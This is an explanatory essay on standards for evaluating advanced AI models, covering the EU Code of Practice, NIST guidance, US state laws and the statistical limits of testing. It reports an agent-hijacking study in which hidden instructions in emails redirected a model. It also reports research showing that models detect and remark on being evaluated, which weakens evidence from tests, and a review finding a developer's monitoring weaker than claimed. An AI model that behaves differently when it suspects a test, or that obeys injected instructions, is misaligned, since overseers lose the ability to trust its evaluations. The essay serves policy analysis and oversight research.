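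Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly for them. The Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone, but participants told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that this did not happen, according to its report *Coded for Privileged Access*. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. About 350 other organisations could attend only large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

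A group of consultancies helped the AI Office run the process and, according to the same investigation, reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. One of them, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Nobody has shown that a consultant distorted a comment, but someone who summarises hundreds of submissions has some control over what a busy chair reads.

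The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that developers should not have to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In the third draft, the chairs moved this risk to a list for "potential consideration". This is better evidence than most of the testimony about JTC 21, because outsiders can compare the lobby papers with two drafts, but it doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too, so the chairs may have had a legal reason for the move.

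Complaints continued until the end of the process. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was closing. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that developers "obtained important concessions" in the final version (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He also said that members of Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

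### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of models with "systemic risk". The chairs assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Each company must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

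Suppose a developer wants to release a model and needs to know whether it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The developer has to run planned tests and also search for abilities nobody expected. Its evaluators need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out its abilities. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

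Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on "light-weight benchmarks", so this exemption depends partly on the kind of quick test that is easiest to get wrong.

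The Code leaves the pass mark to the developer, who defines levels of risk by what a model can do and decides which are acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had left out key performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to measure compliance, and had tightened the reporting duties instead. They told participants not to expect any indicators in the final version.

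The Code defines the state of the art more strictly than the standards for high-risk systems do. Those standards define it as generally accepted good practice, while the Code defines it as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't defend an old test by pointing out that its competitors use it too. But somebody has to decide where the forefront is, and the Code gives little guidance on how.

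That decision will fall largely to the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

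The signatories also help to interpret the Code through a task force chaired by the AI Office. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that one of its meetings dealt with how developers should forecast when their models will reach a higher level of risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

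### Could the Code become a standard?

The chairs called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards", and signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. But the Commission has not asked JTC 21 to turn the Code into a standard, so following the Code still gives developers no presumption of conformity.

Britain has shown that a code can become a standard quickly. In January 2025, the UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and said it would use the text to help create a global standard at ETSI. ETSI published a technical specification that April and a full European standard about a year after the code. This was easier than standardising safety tests of the most capable models, because the code dealt with baseline security, where engineers already agree on many good practices. The government had also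 planned the route to ETSI from the start.

### Governments, companies and expert groups

Nine countries and the EU have a network for comparing how they test models. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. A year after the launch, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work better, because the network mostly studies how to test models and does not certify them.

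In January 2026, CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models, published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and reporting the result with its uncertainty. It does not specify which benchmark to use for a dangerous ability or what score is too high.

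Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as biological risk tests and outside assessment. Only companies that develop advanced models can be members, so the Forum has less outside participation than any of the formal committees.

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR released a template that a developer could fill in to produce the safety framework the Code requires (METR, 2025). It includes a section on standards for model evaluations. The template is in the public domain, so a standards committee could copy it too.

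The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, works on protecting models from theft and sabotage. About 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists, developed the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its acknowledgements include the security chiefs of OpenAI and of a cloud provider, and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, whereas the minimum outside attacker in the EU's Code has about ten professionals and €1 million.

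Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already follow, so a company can adopt it without waiting for a committee. But the company decides which of its models need this protection, and its own security chief can approve the buildings. The draft does not cover how to test what a model can do, and it lists questions its contributors could not settle, such as whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

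| Norm | Who takes part | Movement towards SC 42 or JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 13 appointed experts, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants | No request from the Commission |
| Joint tests by government institutes | Officials and scientists from the member governments | No known project |
| NIST's benchmark guidance | NIST staff, with public comments | No known proposal |
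| Frontier Model Forum reports | Companies that develop advanced models | No known proposal |
| SL5 draft | Security staff from AI companies, government specialists, data centre firms | None announced |

Some of these texts may still reach a committee informally. An engineer who helped write a Frontier Model Forum report can join a national body and submit its text there, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

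### What three American states require

US state laws can give such norms some legal weight before any committee adopts them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe their use of "industry-consensus best practices" as well as formal standards. A Frontier Model Forum report could count as evidence of such a practice. Developers must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any.

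Neither New York nor California prescribes a test for dangerous abilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days to report most incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Without a standard, auditors will probably assess each developer against its own framework. A developer that promised very little could then get a clean report more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

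### How much do results depend on the tester?

The government institutes' joint tests show how hard it is to get comparable results. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise covered two models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safety varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the AI graders. When the network went on to test agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, it said its main aim was to understand problems with the testing methods rather than to judge the models.

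How hard the testers try can matter even more. In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The strongest existing attack in a public test set succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. New attacks, developed with British testers, raised this to 81%. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If a standard had set a limit of 20%, whether the model passed would have depended on which attacks the testers used.

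An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that changing only the scaffold could shift GPT-5's score on a well-known programming benchmark by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Someone also has to grade the results. In 2025 METR gave an agent 18 real programming tasks. Its work passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed it, none of it was ready to use as it stood. Safety tests have a similar problem when the behaviour they look for is rare. If ten of a model's 1,000 answers are dangerous, a grader that catches all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers will report about 60 dangerous answers, or 6%, and about 50 of those will be harmless.

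Even an easy test gives different results depending on how many times the tester asks each question. For *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. A model with a random 3% chance of error on each try would score about the same over five tries (0.97⁵ ≈ 86%), though real errors are probably less random because some questions are harder for a model than others. A standard with a pass mark of 90% would have to specify the number of tries, because that could decide whether these models pass.

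The exam used ordinary questions, so it did not directly test for dangerous behaviour. Very small failure rates can matter for dangerous behaviour, and ruling them out is expensive. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt costs $50 because an agent has to work through a long task, testing one behaviour in one setting costs $1.5 million.

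### Models that suspect a test

Better statistics won't help if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

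Newer models often raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it considered this possibility.

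Standardisation could make this worse. A published test procedure gives every laboratory the same instructions, but it also shows developers, and the models they train on public text, what the test looks like. A neutral body could keep the test scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Outsiders would then have to trust that body, much as they had to trust the NSA about Simon and Speck, though the body could publish scenarios after retiring them.

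METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how these difficulties affect a real safety decision. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

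METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is an argument for a standard on what outside reviewers get to see. Such a standard would be easier to write than a test for misalignment.

### How fast do tests go out of date?

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges published in August 2024. At first, the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them. The comparison is slightly unfair because the newer model had up to 30 attempts at each challenge, but the test could no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

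| Process | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, from first request to citation | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 months |
| An ISO project, up to the approval stage | Present time limit | 36 months, or up to 48 with an extension |
| Cybench, from publication to near-perfect scores | August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 months |
| Britain's security code, from publication to European standard | January 2025 to about the end of the year | About 12 months |
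| EU Code of Practice, from first meeting to publication | September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months |

If a committee had started an ordinary ISO project around Cybench on the day it came out, the test would have been useless halfway through the project. The chairs of the Code suggested reviewing the Code's text about every two years, which would also have been too slow. An undated reference to a test set that someone else maintains would avoid this problem, if the Commission accepted such a reference.

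### Standardise now, standardise the procedure, or wait?

Supporters of standardising soon argue that developers are already making decisions about dangerous models, each using its own tests. Qiao and colleagues call for comparable evaluations across countries and for capability thresholds set before a model is deployed. They found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. Many governments therefore could not easily design tests themselves. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argues that the government institutes should help write the standards because they have the technical staff that many committees lack.

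The case for waiting is that a bad test can be worse than none. A model that passes an official test will look safe to customers and courts even if the test is bad, as a low-tar cigarette did to smokers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that the field was too immature for people to rely on its results in important decisions. The joint tests and METR's review suggest that this is still largely true of tests for misalignment.

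But while standards committees wait for the science to mature, developers decide how to test their own models, and the people who buy those models have even less information than a committee would.

A middle position is to standardise procedure and reporting, which is roughly what NIST's draft and the EU's Code do. As with the risk-management draft, a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. This is a serious problem if the procedure is as loose as "conduct suitable tests", but less so if evaluators must have access to the model without its safeguards, make a minimum number of attempts, have people check a sample of the automatic grades, and publish all of this with the score. An inspector could verify each of these requirements, and none depends on a particular benchmark. The 11% and 81% in the hijacking study would then at least be published with a description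 of how hard the testers had tried.

A standard could also treat a model's success at a dangerous task as stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has the ability to do so, whatever prompt or scaffold the testers used, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A committee could therefore require stronger safeguards whenever a qualified evaluator demonstrates a dangerous ability, without accepting failure as proof of safety. This would work for hacking, where success is easy to recognise. It would work less well for biological weapons, because testers can't safely carry out the whole task and have to rely on substitutes. For hidden deception, there is no agreed sign of success.

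Even this limited approach would have to start soon to help the first auditors. An ISO project that began this month and took the full 36 months allowed would reach the approval stage in December 2029, almost two years after Illinois's audits begin.
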